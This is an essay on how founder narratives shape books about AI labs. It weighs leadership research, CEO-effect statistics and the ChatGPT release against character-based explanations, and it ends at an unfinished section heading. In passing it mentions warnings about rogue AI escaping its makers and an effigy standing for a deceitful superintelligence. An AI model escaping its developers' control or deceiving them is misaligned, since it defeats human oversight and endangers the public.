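# How Silicon Valley founder stories shape the histories of AI labs

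## Founder books and the histories of AI labs

A founder narrative is a company history told mainly through the life, character and choices of the person who started or leads the company. Business writers developed the form in books about Apple, Facebook, Uber and the blood-testing company Theranos. Journalists have applied it to artificial intelligence since 2021, and most book-length histories of the leading AI companies are founder narratives or something close.

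Most of these books focus on three AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, co-founded the oldest, DeepMind, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and now runs it as Google DeepMind. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, with money from Elon Musk and help from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. It added a for-profit subsidiary when costs rose, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. John Lanchester, reviewing several of the AI books for the London Review of Books in 2025, traces Anthropic's founding to Amodei's doubts about how much Altman cared about safety.

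The goal in these histories is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match or outdo people at almost any mental task. AI safety is the research, institutions and policies meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Lanchester contrasts AI safety, which he calls hypothetical, with the harm that AI does now, such as copying authors' books without permission or repeating the prejudices in its training data. The hypothetical harm looked less remote a year later, when the introduction to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) mentioned months of warnings from industry insiders about rogue AI escaping its makers. It added that the executives behind the technology had been fighting over that possibility for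 a decade or more. So a writer who tells the history of an AI lab through its founder also explains, intentionally or not, why the lab was careful or careless.

### Who wrote the books, and from what

Most of the authors covered technology for newspapers or magazines before writing books about the labs. Cade Metz based *Genius Makers* on 400 interviews from eight years at *Wired* and *The New York Times*, plus another 100 he did for the book, according to Calum Chace's *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz*. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* grew from a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin published in *The Wall Street Journal* in spring 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Karen Hao has covered AI since 2018, first for *MIT Technology Review*. Kevin Roose was a technology columnist at *The New York Times* for a decade before he moved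 to *The Atlantic*. Sebastian Mallaby, by contrast, works at a think tank, as a senior fellow in international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Book | Published | Author and job | Main character | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Genius Makers* | March 2021 | Cade Metz, technology correspondent, *The New York Times* | An ensemble, beginning with the researcher Geoffrey Hinton | About 500 interviews |
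| *Supremacy* | 2024 | Parmy Olson, columnist, Bloomberg | Hassabis and Altman as a pair | Her own reporting, after more than 13 years covering technology |
| *The Optimist* | May 2025 | Keach Hagey, reporter, *The Wall Street Journal* | Altman | More than 200 or more than 250 interviews, including hours with Altman |
| *Empire of AI* | May 2025 | Karen Hao, journalist, formerly of *The Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review* | OpenAI under Altman, and the people its growth affects | About 260 people, correspondence and documents |
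| *The Infinity Machine* | March 2026 | Sebastian Mallaby, senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations | Hassabis | Three years of access, with more than 30 hours of conversation with Hassabis |
| *The AGI Chronicles* | October 2026 | Kevin Roose, contributing writer, *The Atlantic* | A handful of executives at all three labs | More than 150 interviews, unpublished documents and memos |

Publishers supplied many of these figures, which are hard to compare. For Hagey's book, W. W. Norton's *The Optimist* page lists more than two hundred interviews, while Linden Tree Books' *The Optimist* page lists more than 250. Chace counts Metz's interviews, but an encyclopedia entry, *Empire of AI*, counts the people Hao interviewed, and one person may give several interviews. Penguin's *The Infinity Machine* page advertises hundreds of hours of interviews, a total that includes Hassabis's inner circle,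 detractors and rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* puts Hassabis's own share at more than thirty hours.

It matters more whether the book's main character talked to the writer. Hassabis talked to Mallaby, and Altman talked to Hagey, although Altman's help was limited. When Hagey asked him how turning OpenAI into a for-profit company fit with its original aim of avoiding an AI arms race, he mostly equivocated, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*. Hao was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, yet she says the company promised for months to cooperate with her book and never did. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the upcoming books about it, and hers was not one of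 them. *Empire of AI* is therefore a write-around, journalists' term for a profile or biography written without the subject's cooperation.

None of the six books centres on Anthropic. The publisher's description on NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* page introduces Anthropic's founders as defectors from OpenAI. Roose's book is also the one most openly presented as outside the genre, since the description on Simon & Schuster's *Kevin Roose* page says it is not a corporate biography. But in praise printed above the NetGalley description, David Pierce of *The Verge* credits Roose with showing how a few executives and their relationships came to decide everyone's future, which is still a founder narrative, though one with more founders.

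### The cooperative biography and the exposé

Older books about Silicon Valley come in two kinds, distinguished mostly by the author's relations with the founder. In a cooperative biography, the founder sits for interviews and gives the author access. Walter Isaacson's *Steve Jobs* (2011) is the model. Jobs authorised the book, gave Isaacson hundreds of hours in the last years of his life, and died a few weeks before it came out. John Paul Rollert, who teaches behavioral science at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, writes in the school's *The Bastard Children of Steve Jobs* that Isaacson's book sold more than three million copies in the United States alone.

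Isaacson was critical of Jobs even though Jobs cooperated with the biography. A former girlfriend told Isaacson that Jobs lacked the capacity for empathy. Isaacson disagreed and came to a harsher conclusion, that Jobs read other people very well and could hurt them at will.

An exposé reveals what a company hid, usually with the help of insiders and documents. The novelist Kathy Wang's CrimeReads list of nonfiction about bad behaviour in Silicon Valley gives the most prominent place to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), on Theranos. It also includes Mike Isaac's *Super Pumped*, on Uber, and Reeves Wiedeman's *Billion Dollar Loser*, on the office-rental company WeWork. Wang notes that Carreyrou and Isaac both end up as characters in their own books, since their reporting became part of the events. The founder is still the main character, but as a villain instead of a hero. Someone who reads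 *Steve Jobs* and then *Bad Blood* will think less of the founder but still have much the same idea of what drives a company.

The AI books borrow from both. Hagey's *The Optimist* is closer to Isaacson. The reviewer Tim Wu, quoted by W. W. Norton, says she wrote with Altman's cooperation but did not produce a hagiography, a distinction that also applies to *Steve Jobs*. Benjamin Wallace-Wells of *The New Yorker*, in Book Marks' digest of reviews, finds her biography more conventional than Hao's *Empire of AI*. Hao's book is the exposé of the group, and Olson, a competitor, calls it one in the praise printed on Hao's own page for the book. It also covers much more than the founder. Penguin Random House's page for it describes an argument about resources: scarce chips, masses of data, badly paid workers in poorer countries who clean that data, and steeply rising energy and water use. Even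 so, the American edition is subtitled *Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, though the British subtitle, *Inside the Reckless Race for Total Domination*, leaves Altman out.

Several writers of founder books have endorsed newer histories of AI labs. Penguin Random House's *Genius Makers* page carries praise from Isaacson, from Ashlee Vance, who wrote a life of Musk, and from Brad Stone, who wrote *The Everything Store*. Isaacson also praises Roose's book. Because blurbs are advertising, they show that publishers expect readers of founder books to buy histories of AI labs, but not that founder books influenced how Metz or Roose worked.

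### Eight conventions

Biographers and investigators draw on a common stock of scenes and devices. These eight recur:

1. The gifted child. Hassabis grows up poor in North London, is a chess prodigy by the age of five and turns down a seven-figure offer before he is eighteen, in the summary at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*.
2. The founding scene. OpenAI's takes place at a Silicon Valley hotel, where Altman gathers a few star researchers and Musk, in Lanchester's retelling, turns up an hour late.
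3. The mentor. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, recalled thinking within about three minutes of meeting the nineteen-year-old Altman that Bill Gates must have been like this at the same age.
4. The early warning sign. Graham also said that Altman, parachuted onto an island of cannibals, would be king in five years. In Hagey's book the remark sounds like a friendly joke; Hao uses it, Lanchester observes, to illustrate an ambition with a tinge of sociopathy.
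5. The betrayed partner. Musk, who funded OpenAI at the start, regarded its deal with Microsoft as a betrayal of the founding purpose.
6. Reconstructed dialogue. A reporter interviews people who were in a room and rebuilds what they said there. In *The Cult of We*, a book about WeWork by Eliot Brown and Maureen Farrell, a banker asks the company's founder, Adam Neumann, whether he smoked pot while filming a video, and Neumann swears on his children that he did not. Fortune printed the scene.
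7. The boardroom showdown. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.
8. The verdict on character. Mallaby writes of Hassabis: "He wants to do good, but can he be good?"

These scenes are true. Hassabis was a prodigy, and Graham said what he is quoted as saying. A scene becomes conventional through how the writer selects it and how much it then has to explain. *Fail Better*, Jesse Barron's Bookforum review of *Billion Dollar Loser*, shows how a founding scene can be used this way. Jobs took the name Apple from an orchard where he pruned trees at weekends, and he could explain that he liked the word because it was fun and softened "computer". Neumann brainstormed for months, until a friend who was a talent agent said "It's WeWork." Barron then finds the same hapless quality in everything that followed, down to the failed stock-market listing. The joke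 is good, but the inference is weak, because a company with a silly name can have sound finances. Barron himself explains that WeWork's trouble was that its costs rose in step with its revenue.

A convention can also lead a writer to put events in the wrong order. Lanchester writes that Musk left OpenAI at the end of 2018, angry about the Microsoft deal. But OpenAI announced Musk's departure from its board in February 2018, and Microsoft didn't invest its first billion dollars until July 2019. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, Hagey gives a different account, in which Musk tried to take over OpenAI and Altman talked board members out of it by arguing that Musk would be too difficult to work with. My guess is that Lanchester made an honest mistake, one that's easy to make because a story about a betrayed partner needs the betrayal to come before the departure.

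Reconstructed dialogue carries a different risk, since the people who remember a conversation usually had a stake in it. Brown and Farrell handle this well in the pot-smoking scene. They note in parentheses that several others at the filming backed Neumann's version, so the reader gets the accusation, the denial and some evidence on who was right. A scene without such a note reads just as vividly, though it may rest on one person's memory.

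Books rely on founder-story conventions more in some chapters than in others. ECU Libraries' contents list for *The Infinity Machine* includes "Destiny", "The Jedi" and "Out of Eden", titles that would suit a saga about any founder, as well as "The agent and the transformer" and "Fermat for biology", which refer to the science.

### How the books shape founders

Founders read these books too. Rollert watched three television dramas from spring 2022 and was repeatedly reminded of Jobs: *Super Pumped*, about Travis Kalanick of Uber; *The Dropout*, about Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos; and *WeCrashed*, about Neumann. He writes that all three founders appear to have read Isaacson's biography and that, if the portrayals are accurate, each took something from Jobs's spiky temper and shaman-like manner.

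The evidence is strongest for Holmes. She kept a photograph of Jobs in her office, wore a black turtleneck in his honour and called her faulty device the iPod of healthcare. Carreyrou reports that Theranos employees could tell which chapter of Isaacson's biography she had reached from the period of Jobs's career she was imitating. For Kalanick, Rollert's Chicago Booth essay, *Steve Jobs's Complex Legacy*, offers little more than a resemblance. Jobs's chief designer told Isaacson that Jobs felt exempt from the normal rules of social engagement, and Kalanick had Uber's engineers find ways to block officials who were trying to enforce the law, but plenty of executives broke rules before the biography came out in 2011. The evidence for Neumann falls somewhere between the two. Rollert points out that he walked barefoot around the office and stared at people in mid-conversation, as Jobs did.

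Rollert only touches on another difficulty. Much of his material is drama, and the scriptwriters could read *Steve Jobs* as easily as Holmes could, so some of the resemblance may have come from the scripts.

Other people's accounts still make the influence plausible. Wang thinks founders take comfort from the biography because people called Jobs a jerk, too, and now nearly everyone reveres him. On the podcast *Instigators of Change*, Brown describes a start-up world that encourages founders to be magnetic and where people talked about Neumann much as they had about Jobs.

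Investors did some of that encouraging. Barron describes a belief among venture capitalists that a founder's personality determines whether a business succeeds. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, had made a fortune by backing the Chinese company Alibaba because of the sparkle in its founder's eyes. When his analysts found that WeWork had missed some of its projections by 80 percent, Son overrode them and trusted his feeling about Neumann. Barron puts the loss at ten billion dollars. Y Combinator taught a milder version of this belief, that a founder's character and talent count for more than the idea. Altman was its prize pupil before he became its head.

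Together, these accounts describe a loop in which biographers explain success by personality, investors pay for personality, and founders learn to supply it. The next biographer then finds a company that really does revolve around one person. Hagey's portrait of Altman fits the pattern in one respect. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Optimist*, stresses that she presents him as a promoter and evangelist, not a coder, and Jobs's partner Steve Wozniak said that Jobs never coded either. Hassabis, who programmed from his teens and won a Nobel Prize for work on proteins, fits the pattern much less well.

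Rollert worries more that a grand aim can be used to excuse bad behaviour. He argues that bankers know they are in it for the money, while a founder who means to put a dent in the universe, as Jobs liked to say, can dismiss a little cruelty and a few lies as minor compared with the goal. Rollert can laugh at this because a ride service or a shared office was never going to change the world deeply. The heads of AI labs make the same kind of claim, but their technology may actually change the world that much. Ridicule is therefore a weaker response to them, and it is harder to say what their aim excuses.

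### The historians' objection

Historians had attacked this way of writing before the AI books appeared. In *Innovators Assemble*, a column in the computing profession's main magazine, Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley (2015) criticized Isaacson's *The Innovators*, a group portrait of the people who created computers and the internet. They compared the book to the *Avengers* films. In both, a team of people with special powers changes the course of history, and the origin story is supposed to explain whatever came later.

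Ada Lovelace is Haigh and Priestley's main test case. In the 1840s she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never built. Isaacson told an interviewer that without her there was a chance that none of today's technology would exist. He treats her having imagined computers as a cause of their being built, but Haigh and Priestley can find no sign that the builders of the first ones learned from her. The most likely candidate is Howard Aiken, who built an early computer at Harvard. He discovered Babbage only after proposing his own machine, and came to Lovelace's work some years after that.

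The second complaint concerns credit. Haigh and Priestley invoke what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which the public remembers the most famous person in a joint project as its chief author, however small that person's part. Isaacson credits Grace Hopper with technical leadership in creating COBOL, a standard language for business programming, but omits Jean Sammet, who made the largest single contribution to its design. He celebrates six women as the programmers of ENIAC, the American wartime computer. More than fifty other women worked on the machine in 1944 alone, many of them wiring and soldering it, and their names survive only in accounting records and personnel forms.

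That detail is relevant to the AI books, whose publishers cite the number of interviews as a mark of authority. Writers interview people whom somebody already thinks worth interviewing. Haigh and Priestley trace many of Isaacson's errors to the oral histories and earlier books he relied on, and they expect his own mistakes to spread in the same way. Isaacson places one of the six, Jean Bartik, in design discussions held before the project recruited her, apparently because he misread her memoir.

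Including more people does not answer the objection either. Haigh and Priestley credit Isaacson with rejecting the lone genius, insisting on the role of teams, and giving a mostly clear and accurate account of Hopper. But they object to the idea that history consists of the deeds of a few great people, and adding great women to the great men does not change that idea. By the same reasoning, Metz's ensemble and Olson's pairing of Hassabis with Altman cover more people without changing what counts as an explanation.

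### What the form gets right

The best defence of founder narratives is that founders often hold unusual power. A review of *The Cult of We* in The A.V. Club grants that coverage centred on personalities makes some sense, because companies so often give their leaders too much control. WeWork's filing for its stock-market listing gave Neumann's wife the right to choose his successor if he died. A history of WeWork that left out the Neumanns' personalities would be a bad one. Mallaby makes a similar case about AI, writing that a remarkably small number of people are bringing a new kind of intelligence into the world by force of will. Anthropic is at least one important example in his favour, as it exists because particular people at OpenAI fell out.

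The form's other advantage is that it can record events while they are still unfolding. Haigh and Priestley could consult ENIAC's payroll because seventy years had passed. Nobody writing about OpenAI in 2024 had an archive like that, and a reporter who waits for one loses the chance to question people while they remember. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Michael Hiltzik is hard on Olson for being too taken with the technology's promise, but he praises her for chronicling a business battle while it was still going on and finds her portraits of Hassabis and Altman vivid. Those portraits may hold the interest of readers who know nothing about neural networks.

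Much depends on which events an author attributes to personality. A character explanation traces an event to someone's personality, while a structural explanation traces it to competition, money, law or the design of an organisation. OpenAI's turn toward profit can be explained either way. One explanation is Altman's appetite for power, which Graham had spotted early. Lanchester also gives a structural explanation, which would have applied under a different chief executive too: training larger models took more computing power than donations could buy, Google already had more of it, and Musk's estimate of a billion dollars to compete turned out to be far too low.

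## Making founders the main characters

Sam Altman objected to having a biography written about him, complaining that writers dwell on individuals at the expense of organisations and movements. Keach Hagey, who wrote the biography, *The Optimist*, replied that AI is a moral project, so the moral formation of the person leading it matters.

A history that leaves out the founder can make a lab's choices look inevitable. In a 2024 blog post, Altman summed up OpenAI's strategy in fifteen words: deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) "worked, got predictably better with scale", and the company gave it more and more resources. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, credits Karen Hao with pointing out whom such accounts omit, above all the contractors who made the strategy workable. Altman's summary also omits Altman himself, so a reader can't tell who chose to spend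 those resources or whether anyone disagreed.

People argued about whether great men make history long before Silicon Valley. Thomas Carlyle lectured in 1840 that the history of the world is the biography of great men, and Herbert Spencer answered a generation later that a society has to produce a great man before he can change it. The Economist read Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* as a "Great Man" history, which fits Mallaby's remark about a few people creating a new intelligence by force of will. But Mallaby also leans toward thinking that a race between the labs was inevitable, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. If the race would have happened anyway, Demis Hassabis's will explains less than a book built around him suggests. The reviewer doubts that the race was inevitable and thinks Mallaby's own evidence suggests that Altman and Elon Musk started it.

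Even if Hagey is right that AI is a moral project, that alone doesn't answer Altman's objection. A leader's morals affect what a company does only to the extent that the leader controls it. Whether Altman's past predicts his conduct is a separate question, and it matters little unless he has that control.

### Stock characters

John Lanchester jokes in the London Review of Books that the AI boom is a story about two men who match the technology age's two main character types. One is the "academically overachieving immigrant", a type that includes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, as well as Musk, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai of Google, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The other is the American college dropout, such as Altman, Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. When Lanchester wrote, men of these two types had founded or were running six of the world's seven most valuable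 companies.

The types describe how people got to Silicon Valley and reveal little about how they run a company. They also fit the AI labs badly, since Altman is the only one of the three lab heads who matches one. Hassabis is a Londoner with a doctorate, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic is an American with one. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, but also as Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in a science fiction novel who decides a war between humans and aliens. The reviewer concludes that he can't be both, because being Ender is a full-time job. I find this a strange way to assess a laboratory, although the same review also gives more ordinary reasons for DeepMind's troubles. The company ran short of money, sold itself to Google largely to get computing power, and around 2019 underestimated how much it could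 gain by making models bigger.

Lanchester's account of Nvidia shows how a main character can get credit for other people's ideas. He organises the company's rise around five bets by Huang. The third was on parallel processing, in which a chip does many small calculations at once, and the fourth was on CUDA, which let scientists with no interest in video games use Nvidia's graphics chips. But Lanchester quotes David Kirk, who was Nvidia's head scientist, telling Huang's biographer Stephen Witt that it took "a fair amount of convincing" to talk Huang into parallel computing, and that the same was true of CUDA. Huang deserves credit for agreeing, since he would have had to answer for a failure, but he saw the point before anybody else only with the fifth bet, on AI.

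Luck gets too little attention in such a story. At least 35 companies were competing to make a chip for video games when Nvidia started, and its first chip failed. Huang laid off most of the staff and staked the company on a later design with 3.5 million transistors. A fault in any one of them would have put Nvidia out of business. Some of the other companies' leaders may have taken equally bold risks, but nobody writes biographies of them.

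### The romance of leadership

In 1985, James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich named the habit of over-crediting leaders "the romance of leadership". According to Hammond, Schyns and colleagues in *The Romance of Leadership*, the archival part of their paper drew on public media, academic journals and undergraduates' interest in leadership. The paper also included three experiments in which participants judged what had caused an organisation's results. Bligh and Schyns report in *The Romance Lives On* that participants attributed extremely good or extremely bad results to the leader more than to subordinates or outside conditions, although the other causes were equally likely. The tendency grew with the size of the result.

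Meindl and his co-authors thought people found it reassuring to believe that somebody was in control, because it made complicated events easier to accept. They also argued that a leader's contribution is usually more limited, and depends more on outside conditions, than people think. In *'No More Heroes'*, Collinson, Jones and Grint (2018) complain that later researchers have often softened or left out this criticism.

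The experiments measured a bias in judgement, so they can't show how much leaders do. A participant who had no grounds for preferring the leader was making a mistake, but a reporter who has interviewed two hundred people may have good grounds. Meindl, who wrote that "it is easier to believe in leadership than to prove it", didn't reject the importance of leaders.

One extension of the theory has not held up well. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students the same kind of financial information about a company but different explanations of its performance: its leadership, the quality of its employees, changes in the market or changes in regulation. Those who read about leadership rated the company as more profitable and less risky. Hammond and colleagues tried to reproduce this in four studies, planning for at least 400 participants in the first. They had to write a new fact sheet,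 about an invented drug company, because Meindl and Ehrlich had never published theirs. The later studies used older and more experienced participants, varied the leader's gender and included failing companies. Together, the four studies didn't support the 1987 result.

That failure does not undermine the 1985 finding, because the 1985 experiments tested whom people credit for a result, while the 1987 experiment tested whether crediting a leader makes the result look better. On this evidence, a founder narrative may well mislead readers about why OpenAI succeeded, but there is less reason to think that it makes them overrate the success.

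Bligh and Schyns describe another experiment, in which Gibson and Schroeder (2003) asked people to assign credit and blame within an organisation. Participants blamed senior managers more than junior employees for failures but didn't credit them more for successes. They also gave a group less credit and less blame than an individual, even though only the label differed. If readers of company histories respond the same way, they will give more credit or blame for the same event when they read "Altman released it" than when they read "OpenAI's leadership released it".

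### How much a chief executive explains

Management researchers have tried since 1972 to measure what chief executives contribute, usually with a method called variance decomposition. They take the yearly return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns) for many companies. They then measure how much of the variation in those returns they can explain as they add the year, the industry, the company and finally the chief executive, in that order. The CEO effect is the extra share they can explain by adding the chief executive.

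Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, illustrate the CEO effect with a company expected to score 6 each year, given its history, industry and the economy. A chief executive who delivers about 6 adds nothing to the effect, while one who stays well above or below 6 for a whole tenure adds a lot, so disastrous executives count as much as brilliant ones. In a typical study from 2007, Crossland and Hambrick attributed 3.6 percent of the variation to the year, 11.8 percent to the industry, 19.1 percent to the company and 13.4 percent to the chief executive, leaving about half unexplained.

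Quigley and Graffin got a CEO effect of 18.0 percent when they added executives to their analysis last and 52.8 percent when they added them first. An executive added first also gets the credit for everything distinctive about the company and its industry, and a founder narrative in effect credits the founder in the same way.

*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) argued that even the smaller figures were mostly due to chance. Fitza kept all the companies, executives and dates but replaced the real returns with random numbers. Although no executive can influence a random number, the method attributed an average of 13.3 percent of the variation to them over 100 trials, compared with 17.7 percent for real returns. After subtracting what chance could produce, Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent was clearly due to chief executives.

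Random numbers produce an effect because tenures are short. If each executive has five or six random results, some will average more than the company's norm and others less, and the method treats the difference as theirs. Simple counting predicts how large this illusion will be. In random data with n observations, each extra free variable accounts for an average share of 1/(n − 1) of the variation. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 yearly observations, 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Once the companies are in the model, the executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 free variables, and 2,228 ÷ 20,347 is about 11 percent. Their own trials with random numbers gave 11.0 percent. (Fitza's figure was higher mainly because Fitza included executives who had served only one year.)

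Quigley and Graffin also found an apparent executive effect in random data, but they objected to Fitza's way of removing it. Adjusted R-squared, an existing statistical correction for adding many variables, reduced the effect to zero in random data while leaving 13.0 percent in real data. They also tried a multilevel model, which estimates how much executives differ as a population instead of fitting each one separately, so a good average over two or three years counts for less.

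| Analysis | CEO effect, real returns | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

I think Quigley and Graffin are right about this illusion. But Fitza's random numbers changed independently every year, and real luck often lasts longer. A new chief executive may launch a successful product that a predecessor developed. Mary Barra inherited a recall of cars with faulty ignitions when she took over General Motors. Quigley and Graffin give both examples and admit that their model can't separate such luck from ability. They expect the luck to cancel out across many executives, because it makes some look better and others worse.

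That would be true of an average, but the CEO effect measures how widely executives differ. Luck that is unrelated to ability makes them differ more, because its variance adds to the variance of ability. In a reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza maintained that the effect is mostly chance and that more advanced methods don't avoid the problem under more realistic assumptions about how chance works.

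Other researchers have mostly argued that chief executives have a substantial effect on firm performance, although Quigley co-wrote much of this work. Quigley et al. (2021) describe growing evidence that the effect is meaningfully large and varies by country. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) asked whether Americans came to see chief executives as more important because they really had become more important, and found that their effect had grown over the decades. If that explanation is right, the attention journalists give founders is partly a response to a real change. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other senior managers and found that the other managers mattered, but less. Managers whom the chief executive had appointed had a large effect, which suggests that some of a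 leader's influence comes through hiring.

These figures are hard to apply to an AI lab. Fitza's study and Quigley and Graffin's both left out companies that had only one chief executive in the twenty years they covered, because nobody can separate that person's effect from the company's. Hassabis has led DeepMind since 2010 and Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so the same rule would exclude both labs. If a founder set habits that later executives kept, researchers may also attribute some of the founder's influence to the company. Return on assets also doesn't measure whether a lab tested a model properly before releasing it.

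Even so, the preferred estimate of Quigley and Graffin, who defend the importance of chief executives, leaves more than three quarters of the variation in company results to other causes.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 lets us compare character and structural explanations more directly. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby says that AI companies were at first fairly cautious about releasing new models. OpenAI then heard that Anthropic was about to release a similar product and hurried out its own. The rumour was false. Anthropic had built a chatbot, but it didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Five months later, Hassabis told him that this was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

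Lanchester, who draws partly on Hagey, describes the release of ChatGPT as a low-key trial. Nobody inside OpenAI expected much from it, because it could do nothing that existing models couldn't. It reached a hundred million users in two months. Lanchester doesn't mention a rumour about Anthropic, but his account is compatible with Mallaby's, since a company can rush out a product it considers minor. In February 2023, Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would release chatbots before its next big model, GPT-4, was ready. The company therefore updated an older model and gave its staff about two weeks to launch it. Roose's report supports Mallaby's account of the haste and the fear of rivals, but not the specific rumour. Mallaby's best access was at DeepMind, a competitor, so I would want to hear from someone who took part in the decision before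 relying on the rumour.

The easy explanation to write, that an ambitious chief executive started a race because he couldn't bear to come second, assumes Altman saw what was at stake. If OpenAI expected a modest trial, he can't have meant to set off a rush for a market of a hundred million people. He may still have been careless about how rivals would react, but that is a different and less dramatic charge.

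Competition alone doesn't explain the release either, because Anthropic had a similar product and many of the same rivals, yet it waited. OpenAI was more willing to go first, perhaps because of Altman, the commercial partnership with Microsoft, or the habit of staging public demonstrations to attract funding. The published accounts don't make clear which. A fair history would have to compare the two companies' decisions in the same months, but a book about one founder tends to treat the other company as background.

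Competition explains what happened next better than personality does. Deck recounts in a review of Hao's book that in December 2022 Google's managers issued a "code red" over the threat to its search business, and that Meta turned from virtual reality toward AI. Hassabis, who had hoped to bring the best researchers together in one careful team, was using the language of war within months. These people had very different temperaments but responded in the same way, so their personalities are unlikely to be the main reason.

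The false rumour was partly bad luck, but OpenAI acted on it because the labs were competing. They kept their plans secret, so OpenAI couldn't easily check what Anthropic intended, and it feared being second. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have waited for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the rumour may have brought the race forward by only a few months. For AI safety, the more important cause was that one popular product could lead several companies to abandon their caution, which would still have been true if OpenAI had had a different chief executive.

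ChatGPT's success also affects how people remember the decision. By 2019 OpenAI had built a system that could beat professional teams at the video game Dota 2, but Lanchester writes that hardly anybody noticed or cared. If people had been as indifferent to ChatGPT, few writers would now search its release for evidence of Altman's character. The experiments by Meindl and his co-authors suggest that extreme results make people look for a leader behind them.

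### Two books that disown the form

Hao writes at the start of *Empire of AI* that "this is not a corporate book." *Asking important questions about AI*, in Position Papers, quotes her description of it as "a prism through which to see far beyond" OpenAI and "a meditation on power". Her central explanation is structural. OpenAI's researchers popularised scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). A company that trusts these laws will keep needing more data, chips, electricity and water, whoever is in charge.

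Hao follows those needs beyond San Francisco, to data workers in Kenya and Colombia and to proposed data centres in Chile and Uruguay. In Montevideo she talked to Daniel Pena, a scholar who sued Uruguay's environment ministry to find out how much water a planned Google data centre would use. He won in 2023. Altman has no part in that episode, and it would be hard to fit into a biography of him.

Hao worked without OpenAI's cooperation. The company refused to speak to her for three years after she published a critical profile, and its press team later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters. Deck suggests that her disclaimer is true in one sense, given how little access she got. But access is a poor test of whether a book is a founder narrative, as *Bad Blood* shows.

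In most other respects, Hao follows the conventions of the founder story, and Deck writes that Hao's book "checks all the boxes of a conventional Silicon Valley page-turner". Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives, and used company memos and Slack messages to reconstruct events inside the company. The book includes betrayed partners, in its account of the departure of Anthropic's founders, as well as a boardroom showdown and a character study of Altman. It also describes two company retreats at which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy that stood for a deceitful superintelligence. Deck admires the argument about empire but finds that Hao often leaves it to return to office intrigue.

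The two halves of the book sometimes overlap in a scene. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Altman at times phoned Nadella every day to beg for more. The scaling strategy caused the shortage, which would have troubled any chief executive, but readers are more likely to remember Altman begging. Deck also notes that Hao spends little time comparing OpenAI with earlier companies that pursued growth above all else, such as Google and Meta. I think this is the book's most serious omission as a structural history. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the pursuit of scale was Altman's own agenda and how much he adopted from the industry around him.

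Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, which Simon & Schuster also declines to call a corporate biography, departs from the form in a different way because it has no single hero. Dozens of people appear over roughly 400 pages, so Bacharach (2026), who reviewed the book for *The New Republic* in *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, asked ChatGPT for a list of characters. With so many people involved, one person's childhood or temperament can't easily explain the whole history.

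Still, the publisher promises an "inside story" told by the people building AGI, which keeps the insider's point of view and leaves the builders to explain their own importance. The public radio station KLCC headlined its item on the book *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds driving the AI race* (2026). The headline presents personal quarrels as the cause of the race, but an editor probably chose the wording, so it is weak evidence of Roose's own view.

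Collinson and colleagues warn that writers who replace the heroic leader with a group can romanticise the group too, and then tend to neglect questions of power. A book with so many executives in it runs that risk. Hao's readers know whom to hold responsible, perhaps too readily, but Roose's readers may assign too little blame. Gibson and Schroeder's participants assigned less blame when a group replaced an individual, though nobody has tested whether a larger cast has that effect on readers of a history.

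## Using a founder's character to judge safety

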